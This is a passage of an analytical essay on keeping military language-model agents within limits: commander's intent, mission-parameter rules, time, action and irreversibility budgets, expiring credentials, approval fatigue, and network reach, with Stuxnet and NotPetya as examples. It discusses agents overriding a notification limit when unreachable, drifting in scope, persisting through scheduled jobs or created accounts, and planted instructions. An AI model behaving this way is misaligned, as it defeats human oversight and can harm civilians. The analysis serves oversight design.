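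Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe how armies make this work through mission command, a philosophy that NATO has adopted and that has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Commanders specify what they want and why, and leave the method to subordinates. They set this out in the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the original orders no longer fit the situation. Acting on one's own judgement within that intent is called disciplined initiative.

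Stating a purpose helps with open texture. In a 1958 reply to Hart, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but Hart's rule against vehicles in the park was probably not aimed at memorials. Fuller argued that even apparently clear cases require some idea of what a rule is for. If the intelligence officer adds "so that we can estimate how many days the brigade can keep moving", the task no longer includes the insurers and banks, and the amount of fuel at each site matters more than who owns it.

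Along with a purpose to pursue, armies give subordinates rules of engagement, which are orders about when, where and against whom troops may use force. These rules often require a higher commander's approval for certain actions.

The precedent shows that commanders can delegate interpretation without giving up command. It does not quite settle whether agents can meet Davidovic's standard, because when a captain interprets a colonel's order, the captain's own human judgement still explains what happened. The precedent therefore applies to agents only if they share whatever makes a captain's interpretation acceptable.

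Hepworth and colleagues think much of this carries over. They want to replace meaningful human control as the standard with "meaningful human command", under which a machine acts on its own within a commander's intent. They start from a 2020 assessment in which Robert Bunker found mutual trust inapplicable to machines and gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. They keep the "no" for mutual trust and change the four mixed verdicts to "yes", although they qualify shared understanding as functional confidence and describe initiative as functionally bounded.

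These changes are based largely on a fictional story. A commander under fire tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one and tells it to put concealment before speed. If it leaves the route and adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and include a recommendation. Dust then slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, which is within the limit. Later a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves.

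Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and most people would want the vehicle to keep going. The example is weak evidence because they wrote both the machine's interpretation and the commander's approval. It also shows how a stated limit can fail, since the commander's order did not specify whether to wait for an answer, and the vehicle relaxed the limit when nobody could correct it. If the fuel agent is told to consult the officer before it enters any civilian network, and the link fails, the same reasoning would let it enter without doing so because the map would otherwise go out of date.

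The story also understates how much officers and their subordinates have in common. They have usually attended similar schools and exercises, and a colonel may have watched a particular captain handle vague orders for years. Hepworth and colleagues call for realistic joint training with machines, which could give a commander a sense of an agent's habits. But they acknowledge that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side, and that machine understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Unlike a captain growing a year older, a new version of the model could also make some of the commander's experience obsolete.

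Asking back transfers better to agents. In the story the vehicle gives a "back brief", in which a subordinate repeats the mission, the chosen approach and the main constraints before starting. An agent can do this easily. It could show the officer the main readings of "supporting" and ask which one to use. This would resolve many doubts about wording and some about methods, but not the case of the hospital's generator tanks, which arises only on the third day. The agent would then have to recognise that the case is new and stop to ask, and Davidovic's first premise is that the agent decides when to do that.

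Liability in an army identifies someone to hold responsible after a wrong and gives people a reason to be careful beforehand. On the first purpose, Hepworth and colleagues point out that people always make the decisions that lead to a system's deployment, so a chain of responsibility exists. Under the CCW's rolling text, responsibility likewise stays with states and individuals and cannot be transferred to machines. The second purpose has no obvious equivalent for an agent, which does not risk a court martial or losing its career, as a captain does, when it reads an order too broadly. Making the officer liable for the agent's reading gives the officer a reason to narrow the task, but this influences the agent only through limits that it follows or that software imposes.

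Many states accept that humans can exercise control without supervising every step. During the CCW expert group's final session, Singapore objected to wording that seemed to require constant human control, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds (United Nations, 2026). Israel said that people may exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters and mission planning. The ICRC agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Delegating the method is compatible with this requirement as long as the instruction and other limits confine the effects, but the sentence about the fuel network hardly confines them on its own.

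### When a new interpretation changes the mission

Under paragraph III.7.C of the December 2025 version of the CCW text from the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that no autonomous weapon can "significantly" change its own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning", unless a human intervenes. The text covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target, so it does not apply to the fuel agent. It is still useful to ask whether an agent that reinterprets its task would break such a rule.

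The text does not define mission parameters. They are probably the limits in paragraph 7.B, such as duration and geographical scope, and a munition can store most of these as settings. An engineer can lock the settings, and an inspector can compare them before and after a flight. The fuel agent's parameters are a sentence, and its wording will be the same at the end of the month even if the agent has come to interpret it differently. If the parameters are only the words, reinterpretation can never modify them, and 7.C would be almost meaningless for agents. It makes more sense to treat the scope of the task as the parameter. An agent that starts to treat new kinds of action as authorised has then modified its mission, even though nobody has edited the sentence.

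This interpretation still misses some cases. Suppose the agent treats civilian hauliers as part of the network from its first step. It has misread the officer, perhaps badly, but it has not modified anything, because it never worked within a narrower scope. If it instead keeps to military depots until Thursday and then adds hauliers because the depots yielded little, it has changed its scope. The hauliers suffer the same intrusion in both cases. A rule against modification needs a starting point, such as a back brief in which the officer approves the kinds of site and the permitted means.

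It is also unclear which changes are significant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, from a disarmament programme that follows the talks, recorded some concern about the word "significantly". Adding a fifteenth military depot to the map is presumably insignificant, while moving from photographs to computer intrusion is not. Moving from depots that supply the brigade to depots that could supply it is harder to classify. An agent's model usually isn't retrained during a task, but its interpretation of the task can shift as its working text and stored notes change. Despite the reference to machine learning, the word "including" leaves room for such changes.

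Even with a clear starting point and threshold, officers may be unable to tell whether an agent has changed its mission. Richard and colleagues illustrate this in a scenario called "Initiative or insubordination", in which a system coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. The system may be responding to new intelligence, as it is meant to, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The new list of priorities looks the same in both cases. Each change also creates new tasks for the units below, so the doubt extends to those tasks, and the commander no longer knows which assumptions lie behind the current priorities.

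Something similar could happen with the fuel map. Suppose the agent stops watching a depot and turns to a civilian railway yard. It may have found that the brigade now receives fuel by rail, and so still be following the instruction under new conditions. Or it may have begun to read "supporting" as "able to support", which would widen its task. An officer cannot tell which from the map alone, and would need to know what evidence preceded the change and whether the old reading would have led to the same result. Richard and colleagues report that the proposed measures of goal drift are early and not standardised, and that separating drift from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem.

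One response would be to forbid the system to make any change. In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to retain assurances that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. This would remove the argument over "significantly", but if parameters include every interpretation of the task, the agent would have to ask about each new depot. The rule is workable only if someone first specifies which parts of the task the agent may adjust.

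Türkiye took a more permissive view on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. It said it understood paragraph 36D, which appears to be the successor to 7.C, to allow autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. This is sensible for a munition that steers around a hill inside its permitted area. For an agent, however, this interpretation makes the rule only as strict as the original instruction. An officer who types one broad sentence may have authorised most of the 32 readings in advance, and the agent could move from one to another while staying within its parameters. To prevent that, someone has to turn the sentence into permissions and prohibitions that software can check.

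## Limits on time

A deadline is the easiest limit for software to check, since every computer has a clock. For a loitering munition, a deadline ends the operation before the commander's information about the surroundings is out of date, and it also limits how many vehicles the munition can encounter. A single time limit can do both because the munition does not control how fast vehicles arrive. A language-model agent, however, largely sets its own pace, and its actions change the situation the commander is trying to follow.

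### Which quantity to limit

Suppose the intelligence officer gives the fuel agent one hour. Tankers leave and depots empty during that hour, and the time elapsed is a fair measure of how far these changes can go. But the officer also needs to know which archives the agent has searched, whose computers it has entered and how it now interprets "supporting". Every action the agent takes puts that knowledge out of date, however little time has passed.

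A cap on the number of actions deals with this problem, but it does not limit how much time passes between them. An agent that waits two days for a reply before taking its tenth action may be relying on information that is two days old.

A computing budget caps how much text the model may process or how much money the run may cost. It can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but the amount of computing an agent uses is a poor measure of its effects. Reading a year of shipping records uses a lot of computing without changing anything, while deleting them takes a command of a few words, which uses very little.

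The interval between human reviews is the closest equivalent to a munition's deadline, because the officer's picture of the situation is updated only when someone checks what the agent has done. But if the interval is measured only in minutes, a fast agent can do a great deal between reviews. It makes more sense to require a review after a set time or a set number of actions, whichever comes first, and to keep a computing budget as a backup limit.

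Data from civilian use show that an agent's running time can reveal little about how much it does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that its coding agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. Anthropic warned that duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because better models finish the same work sooner and sub-agents work in parallel. Both shorten a run without reducing what the agent does in it.

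### How much work one run can hold

The American non-profit METR evaluates AI models on a set of mostly software tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. At the end of 2025, METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks in November. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant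 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

METR explains that an agent's horizon measures task difficulty, not running time. A 10-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can safely run for ten hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so work that would take a person ten hours might take the agent two or three. A horizon also does not limit how long an agent can keep going. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a short horizon could add depots to a map for months.

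METR's time horizons are also measured at success rates far below what a commander would want. METR publishes them for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. More importantly, a horizon is based on whether the agent finishes the task, not on how it does so. An agent that mapped the fuel network by breaking into a neutral country's haulage firm would still be counted as successful.

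METR's tasks are also tidier than intelligence work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The time horizons are uncertain even for software. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. But systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 10-hour horizon might really be about 4 hours or 23 hours.

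The figures do show that a single instruction can now start hours' worth of skilled work without human intervention, and sub-agents multiply the amount of work. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model could direct sub-agents and remain coherent over billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in one continuous session.

### The chance of at least one breach

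Suppose that each action has a probability *p* of leaving the task's scope, and that the actions are independent. The chance that none of *n* actions does so is (1−*p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1−*p*)ⁿ

Suppose each action has an independent chance *p* of causing a breach, and let *p* be 1 in 2,000, an invented figure. An agent working alone might take 60 actions in an hour, which gives a 3% chance of at least one breach. If it divides the work among parallel sub-agents that take a total of 3,000 actions in the same hour, the chance is 78%.

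| Actions between reviews | Time at 60 an hour | Time at 3,000 an hour | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 minutes | 18 seconds | 0.7% |
| 60 | 1 hour | 72 seconds | 3% |
| 750 | 12.5 hours | 15 minutes | 31% |
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 1 hour | 78% |

To keep the risk at 3% over 3,000 actions, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Real errors are not independent. In METR's data on repeated attempts, the failures of an agent running GPT-5 were concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of roughly its horizon length, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

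Breaches of scope could cluster in the same way. Suppose that in one run out of a hundred the agent misreads "supporting" at the start, and 5% of its actions then leave the scope. No actions leave the scope in the other runs. The average is still 1 in 2,000. The chance of any breach in a run of 3,000 actions is only about 1%, but a run that goes wrong contains about 150 of them. If runs are capped at 60 actions, the chance stays at about 1%, but a bad run contains only about three breaches. The cap hardly reduces the chance that a misreading causes a breach here, but a reviewer could notice the misreading after three breaches instead of 150.

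The error rate may also rise during a run. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces. It cites research in which agents did markedly worse on longer sequences of actions, partly because errors accumulated. If *p* starts at 1 in 2,000 and doubles after each thousand actions, the chance of at least one breach in 3,000 actions is 97%, compared with 78% if *p* stays constant. An error rate from short tests would therefore understate the risk of a long run, and Braga and colleagues want robustness reported separately for different task lengths.

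### What outlasts the run

When a munition's timer disarms it, it causes no new effects. Stopping an agent may leave a good deal behind. Suppose the fuel agent stops at 18:00 as ordered:

- Its stored notes still describe a civilian haulier's yard as a "brigade fuel site", and a later session may retrieve them.
- A scheduled job that it set up to "keep the picture current" still queries a database every night.
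- A password that it found, or an account that it created, still opens the haulier's dispatch system.
- Entries that it added to a shared target database are still there, as are any settings that it changed.
- A planning staff, or another agent, has already copied part of the map into a strike plan.

Scheduled work is a common feature of current products. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists schedules, loops and background sessions among the functions of the leading coding agents.

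The command can delete notes and jobs on its own systems fairly easily. Closing an account on the haulier's computer is harder, because someone has to enter that computer again. Withdrawing a plan means finding everyone who received it, including any agents that have since summarised it for others.

Some effects cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and developers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate 3,000 actions would include about 24 irreversible ones. Claude classified the actions in Anthropic's sample, and nearly half were software engineering, so the rate for military work could be quite different.

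Landmines also have effects that outlast an operation, and the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines addresses this with numerical limits. No more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. With such a battery, the mine becomes inert by default, without anyone having to send a signal or make a decision.

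Paragraph III.7.D of the December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS extends this idea to autonomous weapons. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. This wording allows a state to rely on an off-switch alone, which would not work on a weapon beyond radio contact.

Copying this paragraph into a rule for agents would not be enough, because someone who shut down the fuel agent's program would have deactivated it in a timely manner, but the nightly job and the haulier's account would remain. The rule would also have to cover what the agent has created. The orchestrator could record every job, account, note and recipient during the run. When the run ends, ordinary software could remove whatever is on the command's own systems and give the officer a list of the rest.

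An agent's speed also changes what counts as "timely" intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a person who supervises an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a way to do so. An agent that takes 3,000 actions an hour will take another 100 if an officer needs two minutes to notice a problem and press the stop button.

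### Ways to make permission expire

Agents log in to other systems with credentials, such as passwords or digital tokens. A credential that expires is the closest equivalent of the mine's battery. The receiving system checks the time and refuses the credential after the deadline, whatever the model outputs. This works well for the command's own databases. It fails if the agent can use a short-lived credential to create a permanent account, so the credential must not allow this. Sub-agents also need credentials that expire no later than the main agent's. A foreign firm's computer will not enforce the command's deadline, so the command has to cut that connection from its own side.

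An action budget is a counter in the orchestrator that covers the agent and all its sub-agents. A plain count gives viewing a photograph the same weight as entering a network. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes a framework for governing military agents, instead gives each tool call an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. The software adds up the scores, and the agent pauses for human authorisation once the total reaches a budget that the commander has set. In an illustrative mission, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and a shared budget of 25, so the group has to pause before all eight can use their full budgets.

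The scoring is the weak part of this scheme. Someone has to decide beforehand how irreversible each action is, but the same login may be harmless in one network and disastrous in another. Scores are also capped at 1, so a drone with a budget of 5 could take five of the most irreversible actions possible before it had to pause. Actions that serious need separate approval, however much of the budget is left.

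Permission can also lapse unless a human renews it. Sahoo has agents send a summary of their state at fixed intervals, every 15 minutes in the drone mission. If a checkpoint is missed or nobody confirms it, the agent may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. The default is the opposite in Hepworth and colleagues' story, where a vehicle that cannot reach its commander takes the longer detour anyway. An agent that takes 3,000 actions an hour can still take 750 between checkpoints, with a 31% chance of a breach in the worked example, so it also needs a limit on the number of actions.

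All these mechanisms require a safe state, in which the agent can stop without causing harm. In Sahoo's framework, restrictions tighten in steps as a composite score for human control falls, and at the lowest level only "predefined safe behaviour" remains. Someone has to define that behaviour for each mission. The fuel agent might finish the record it is writing, close its connections, cancel its scheduled jobs and tell the officer. It should also stamp the map with the time of the last update, because people will keep using the map after it stops updating. The framework has no field results; Sahoo demonstrates it on an invented scenario with invented scores.

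### Stopping midway

A hard deadline can itself do harm if it stops an agent partway through a task. A munition that runs out of time can usually come down in an empty field, but an agent rerouting fuel deliveries may have cancelled the old convoys and not yet booked the new ones. An agent defending a network may cut off an infected section that includes a hospital's link, then stop before restoring it. An adversary could also exploit the deadline by jamming the agent's communications, so that nobody can renew its permission and the defence shuts down.

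This is a good argument against cutting an agent off at an arbitrary moment, but it doesn't show that agents should run without limits. Database engineers have long dealt with the same problem by grouping changes into transactions, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. Where an agent's actions can be grouped this way, the orchestrator can block any group that the agent cannot finish in the time remaining.

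A military command can set two deadlines for an agent. After the first, the agent may not start anything new and keeps only the permissions it needs to complete or reverse what it has begun. After the second, its credentials expire. Software must check the agent's closing steps against a list of permitted ones, because an agent that decides for itself what counts as finishing could treat most of the original task as work still to be finished.

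Some tasks have no safe state. An agent defending a network against an intrusion leaves it exposed whenever the agent stops, and reversible actions alone may not hold the attacker off. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that reaches its limits can seek further input from an operator instead of stopping, but this works only if an operator is available. For such tasks, the command has to either keep a person or a simpler automatic defence ready to take over, or accept the risk of permitting the agent to run longer and say so beforehand.

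### When renewal becomes routine

A permission that lapses every 15 minutes needs 96 renewals a day, and people who confirm the same thing often enough stop looking at it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

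The same announcement describes a more worrying experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a reason to publish this, since it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment. An officer on a real operation would presumably take more care, but would also be tired and busy.

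People may review requests more carefully when asked about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. An officer who is asked only whether an agent should continue may approve by reflex, so a renewal request should include details to judge, such as the kinds of site the agent has added since the last review, the systems it has entered and the people who have received its results.

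In Anthropic's data on autonomy, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in. Supervising this way may suit an officer who can follow the work as it happens, but not one who is asleep or responsible for ten agents.

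Automatic checks can do some of the officer's work. In the same experiment, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. A similar reviewer could clear routine actions and leave only a few decisions to the officer. But it is a poor substitute for the renewal itself, which exists so that a person can compare the agent's activities with what the command has learned since, such as a ceasefire or a hospital that has moved.

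A command can measure whether its officers still use judgement when they grant renewals. Braga and colleagues propose recording how long people take to approve an agent's recommendations and how often they overrule the agent. If officers renew within four seconds and have not refused once in a month, the deadline no longer limits the agent. Inspectors could also use the method of Anthropic's experiment and occasionally insert a renewal request that an attentive officer should refuse.

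## Limits on area: networks, systems and data

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that circles for up to nine hours over an area people have designated and attacks enemy radars there. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Eric Talbot Jensen, 2020) cites a suggestion that the Harpy's range limits could be a model for controlling autonomous weapons without constant monitoring. For such a weapon, a geographic limit determines where it can act and roughly whom it can harm.

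A language-model agent has no position on the map. The officer, the computers that run the agent and the fuel depots it is studying may be on three continents. Rickli and Knappe point out that people still determine the environments agents operate in, so a commander can limit which computers an agent may reach. But that limit does not determine whom the agent's actions will affect.

### Substitutes for the box on the map

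What a command could limit instead depends on the work.

| Work | What a limit could list | Example for the fuel task | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Address ranges, machines, accounts | One depot's stock-control server, through one account | Other systems that depend on the server |
| Intelligence | Sources and databases | The command's own imagery and reports | What people do with the finished map |
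| Planning | Units, theatre, recipients | Supply units in the northern sector, with results going to one staff | Units elsewhere that lose fuel or lorries |

A limit on sources controls what an intelligence agent can read, but not what it can write about. An agent confined to the command's archives can still add a haulier from a neutral country to the map if a report names the firm. Software can restrict satellite images to the northern sector because each image carries coordinates. An intercepted message may carry none, and a bank record may give only the address of a head office far from the tankers. The software must either exclude these records or leave the model to judge where they belong, in which case that part of the limit becomes a stated one.

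A smaller box for a munition makes it easier for the commander to know what is inside, but limiting an agent to fewer sources may keep it from finding information about civilians. For example, the record showing that a fuel yard also supplies ambulances could be in a civilian register that the agent is not allowed to open.

When an agent drafts plans, software can reject any proposal that names a unit outside an approved list. That check will not detect a plan that draws on a shared reserve and leaves an unlisted unit without fuel. The list of people who receive the plan matters at least as much, since a plan has no effect until someone acts on it. If the plan goes to only one staff, people there can catch a mistake before it spreads, unless their own software forwards the plan automatically.

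### A network address is not a place

A firewall can limit a cyber task by comparing computers' numerical network addresses with a list, but an address identifies a point of connection that many computers may share. Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013), in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, give this as a reason not to rely on addresses alone. Stuxnet, a self-copying program or "worm" that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, infected about 100,000 computers but only just over 40,000 external addresses were counted, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*. That is roughly 2.5 computers per address.

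Network addresses also move between users. A cloud company may give one customer's address to another, and a laptop gets a new address when it joins a hotel's network. Suppose a command lists 200 enemy addresses and 2% of them pass to new holders each week. After four weeks, 15 or 16 of the 200 belong to someone else. A list of permitted addresses therefore needs an expiry date, much as the box that limits a munition's area does when traffic there is about to change.

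Raymond and colleagues describe other ways to recognise a target, sorted into "planes". The physical plane includes serial numbers and attached equipment, the logical plane includes addresses and software settings, and the persona plane includes user accounts. A check that combines several of these is harder to satisfy by accident. A single proxy for location can be crude. For example, the first version of Conficker, a worm from 2008, left a computer alone if its keyboard was set to Ukrainian, even if the computer was outside Ukraine.

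Better recognition takes more intelligence. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* rates the intelligence needed for a successful cyberattack as usually high compared with that needed for a physical attack. An agent may have to log in to a machine to find out whose it is, and if it is the wrong machine, the limit has already failed.

### One system with military and civilian users

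Even a correctly identified machine may serve both military and civilian users, whom the law treats differently. Suppose the enemy brigade's depot and a civilian fuel distributor keep their stock records on the same rented server. A firewall can only allow or block access to the whole server. An account restricted to the depot's records keeps the agent out of the distributor's data, but if the agent overloads the server, both customers lose access.

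Military and civilian users may also have separate machines of the same kind. Raymond and colleagues imagine malware that is designed to shut down the controls in a munitions factory but accidentally shuts down a hospital's power controls. Moyes described the same problem with target profiles. A commander can at least watch a road to see who uses it, but will probably never see the contract that lists a rented server's customers.

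### Stuxnet

Stuxnet and NotPetya were worms whose effects spread from machine to machine. Neither contained a language model, but both acted without a person approving each step.

Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the attackers could not count on directing the worm once it was inside. According to Symantec, they built everything the sabotage required into the program. Nearly all human control over the damage therefore came at the design stage.

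Stuxnet's strictest limit was in effect a very narrow target profile. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, explain that the worm released its payload, the part that does damage, only if it found a certain Siemens controller connected to equipment running in the range Natanz used. The worm's other limits had mixed results.

| Limit | Did it hold? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
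| Payload only for one configuration of equipment | Yes | No destruction outside Natanz |
| Automatic spread only through trusted networks | Only in form, because those networks reached well beyond the plant | About 100,000 infected computers, some 40% of them outside Iran |
| Deletion from a USB stick after three infections | Disputed | Sticks carried the worm to new organisations |
| Self-deletion after 21 days | No, according to Raymond and colleagues | Copies survived |
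| End date of 24 June 2012 | Written into the code, but about three years after release | Too late to prevent the spread |

The attackers used a recruited insider to deliver the first version of the worm directly to the plant. For a later version, they infected five outside contractors that also had other customers. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, and concluded that the worm got out because those organisations worked with partners. Kaminska and colleagues consider the wider spread very probably unintentional, while Symantec allows that the attackers may have accepted it in order to reach a disconnected network. The attackers seem to have left the worm on other people's systems when they could have deleted it, which suggests that the spread did not trouble them much.

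The sources disagree about whether the limit of three infections per stick worked. Symantec treats it as working code that slowed the spread, but thinks the small number of recovered samples explains more of the pattern. Raymond and colleagues report that neither this limit nor the 21-day one worked. Even a working per-stick limit does not bound the total number of infections. If every newly infected computer passes the worm to one fresh stick, and each stick infects three more computers, the tenth round alone adds 3¹⁰ = 59,049 infections. A cap on each sub-agent of a language-model agent has the same weakness if sub-agents can create more sub-agents.

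Stuxnet's end date had little effect, though the code was not at fault. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* dates the first known variant to 23 June 2009 and reports that the worm would stop infecting USB sticks on 24 June 2012. By then researchers had been studying it in public for two years.

The limit on Stuxnet's payload did the most to prevent unintended damage. The oil company Chevron found the worm on its systems and suffered no damage. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, said the worm seemed "governed by a team of Washington lawyers". Owners of infected systems still had to find and remove it, and Rowe, in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, estimated the collateral damage at $2.9 million.

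### NotPetya

The NotPetya malware appeared in 2017, during the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and several governments attributed it to Russia. It looked like ransomware, which locks a computer until the owner pays, but it made infected computers permanently unusable. The attackers distributed it through an update to M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting software in Ukraine.

The choice of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, as the entry point was the only thing resembling an area limit, and it worked poorly. Any organisation that files taxes in Ukraine may use M.E.Doc, including multinational companies with networks in many other countries. The worm spread through those networks by itself. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers.

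Kaminska and colleagues found no mechanism in NotPetya for distinguishing between targets before it released its payload. Yet the compromised update let the attackers collect the registration number that Ukraine gives every organisation doing business there, so they could tell whose computers they had entered. Kaminska and colleagues take this as a sign that the attackers wanted the worm to spread widely and knew that it would. Britain condemned the worm's "indiscriminate design", and the White House called the attack reckless.

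Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread through trusted networks to computers around the world. They differed in harm mainly because Stuxnet ran a check before delivering its payload and NotPetya did not. Kaminska and colleagues therefore consider a worm's design indiscriminate if it spreads itself and cannot distinguish between systems when it delivers its payload. They do not treat self-spreading alone as proof.

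A check like Stuxnet's would be difficult to build for a language-model agent. The worm had one harmful function, so its makers could put a fixed test before it. An agent with access to a network might copy a file, change a record or shut down a machine, and each action would need its own test. For example, ordinary software could refuse any change to a machine whose serial number is not on an approved list. An instruction to "act only on military systems" would be a stated limit and give much weaker protection.

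### Enforced limits on reach

The strongest way to limit an agent's reach is to run it on computers with no connection to anything else. The fuel agent would get a copy of the imagery archive, so if it deleted something, the original would be unaffected. But the copy would go out of date, so the agent could not "keep the picture current". The isolation must also hold in practice. Natanz had no internet connection, but people carried Stuxnet in, and in 2026 a misconfigured test environment let AI models break into real outside systems.

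A one-way data link lets new imagery into an isolated agent's network but does not let the agent send anything back along the link. A common design has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, so the hardware provides no path for a reply. The link does not filter content, so a document with an adversary's instructions planted in it can also enter. The finished map has to leave by another route. If an officer reads it and then carries it out, where it goes depends on that officer.

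When a task requires a live connection, a firewall can allow connections to a list of permitted destinations and block all others, including those nobody thought to forbid. However, a permitted destination can pass data or requests on to others that are not on the list. An agent allowed to use a mail server can reach anyone with an email address, and a search tool that runs on another company's computers may connect to sites without going through the command's firewall. The list has to cover every tool and sub-agent, and someone has to check what each destination can forward.

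Separate accounts help where the address list cannot, as with the shared server. The server gives the agent's account access only to the depot's records and checks this at every request. Officers sometimes let an agent use their own account for convenience, but the agent then has all of the officer's access, and the logs no longer show which of them did what. A separate account also provides little protection if the agent finds somebody else's password in a file and the server accepts it, so the server should accept each account only from particular machines.

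### Where an agent acts and where its effects end

These measures check whether the agent may send a message to a given computer, but not what happens after the message arrives. Suppose the agent may alter only one database, the command's own record of supply priorities, and it lowers the priority of one depot. The firewall and account restrictions all work, but the delivery software reads the change and sends the convoys elsewhere. Two days later, a civilian clinic that drew on the depot has no diesel for its generator.

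This gap matters more in computer networks than on a battlefield. According to the National Academies' comparison, direct effects usually matter most in a physical attack, while indirect effects usually matter most in a cyberattack. The direct effects of a cyberattack can often be reversed quickly, but restoring the depot's priority does not recover the two days the clinic lost.

A simple model shows why a limit on reach may do little about indirect effects. Suppose that each disturbed system disturbs *r* others on average, and that the chain continues in the same way. If *r* is below 1, a single change eventually disturbs

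1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

systems on average, counting the first. That is 2 systems when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If *r* is 1 or more, the average has no limit except the size of the network. Confining the agent to 10 machines instead of 100 removes nine-tenths of the possible starting points, but it doesn't change *r*. Stuxnet's ten initial infections led to 12,000 that Symantec could trace, or 1,200 for each starting point.

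In this model, a small error in *r* can cause a large error in the forecast. A commander who puts *r* at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will expect half the true number of disturbances. The value of *r* depends on how other people built and connected their systems, which few commanders will know. Commanders can lower it by choosing machines that little else depends on, by letting the agent read but not change anything, or by having a person check results before other systems receive them. In real networks, *r* also varies widely between machines, so an average can hide the one server that a whole city relies on.

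### The law on foreseeing and limiting effects

Humanitarian law restricts an attack's effects as well as its aim. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI report (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), lists three kinds of attack that the law prohibits as indiscriminate: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and those using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A list of permitted destinations helps a commander avoid the first two kinds, but it is much weaker evidence that an attack's effects will stay within legal limits.

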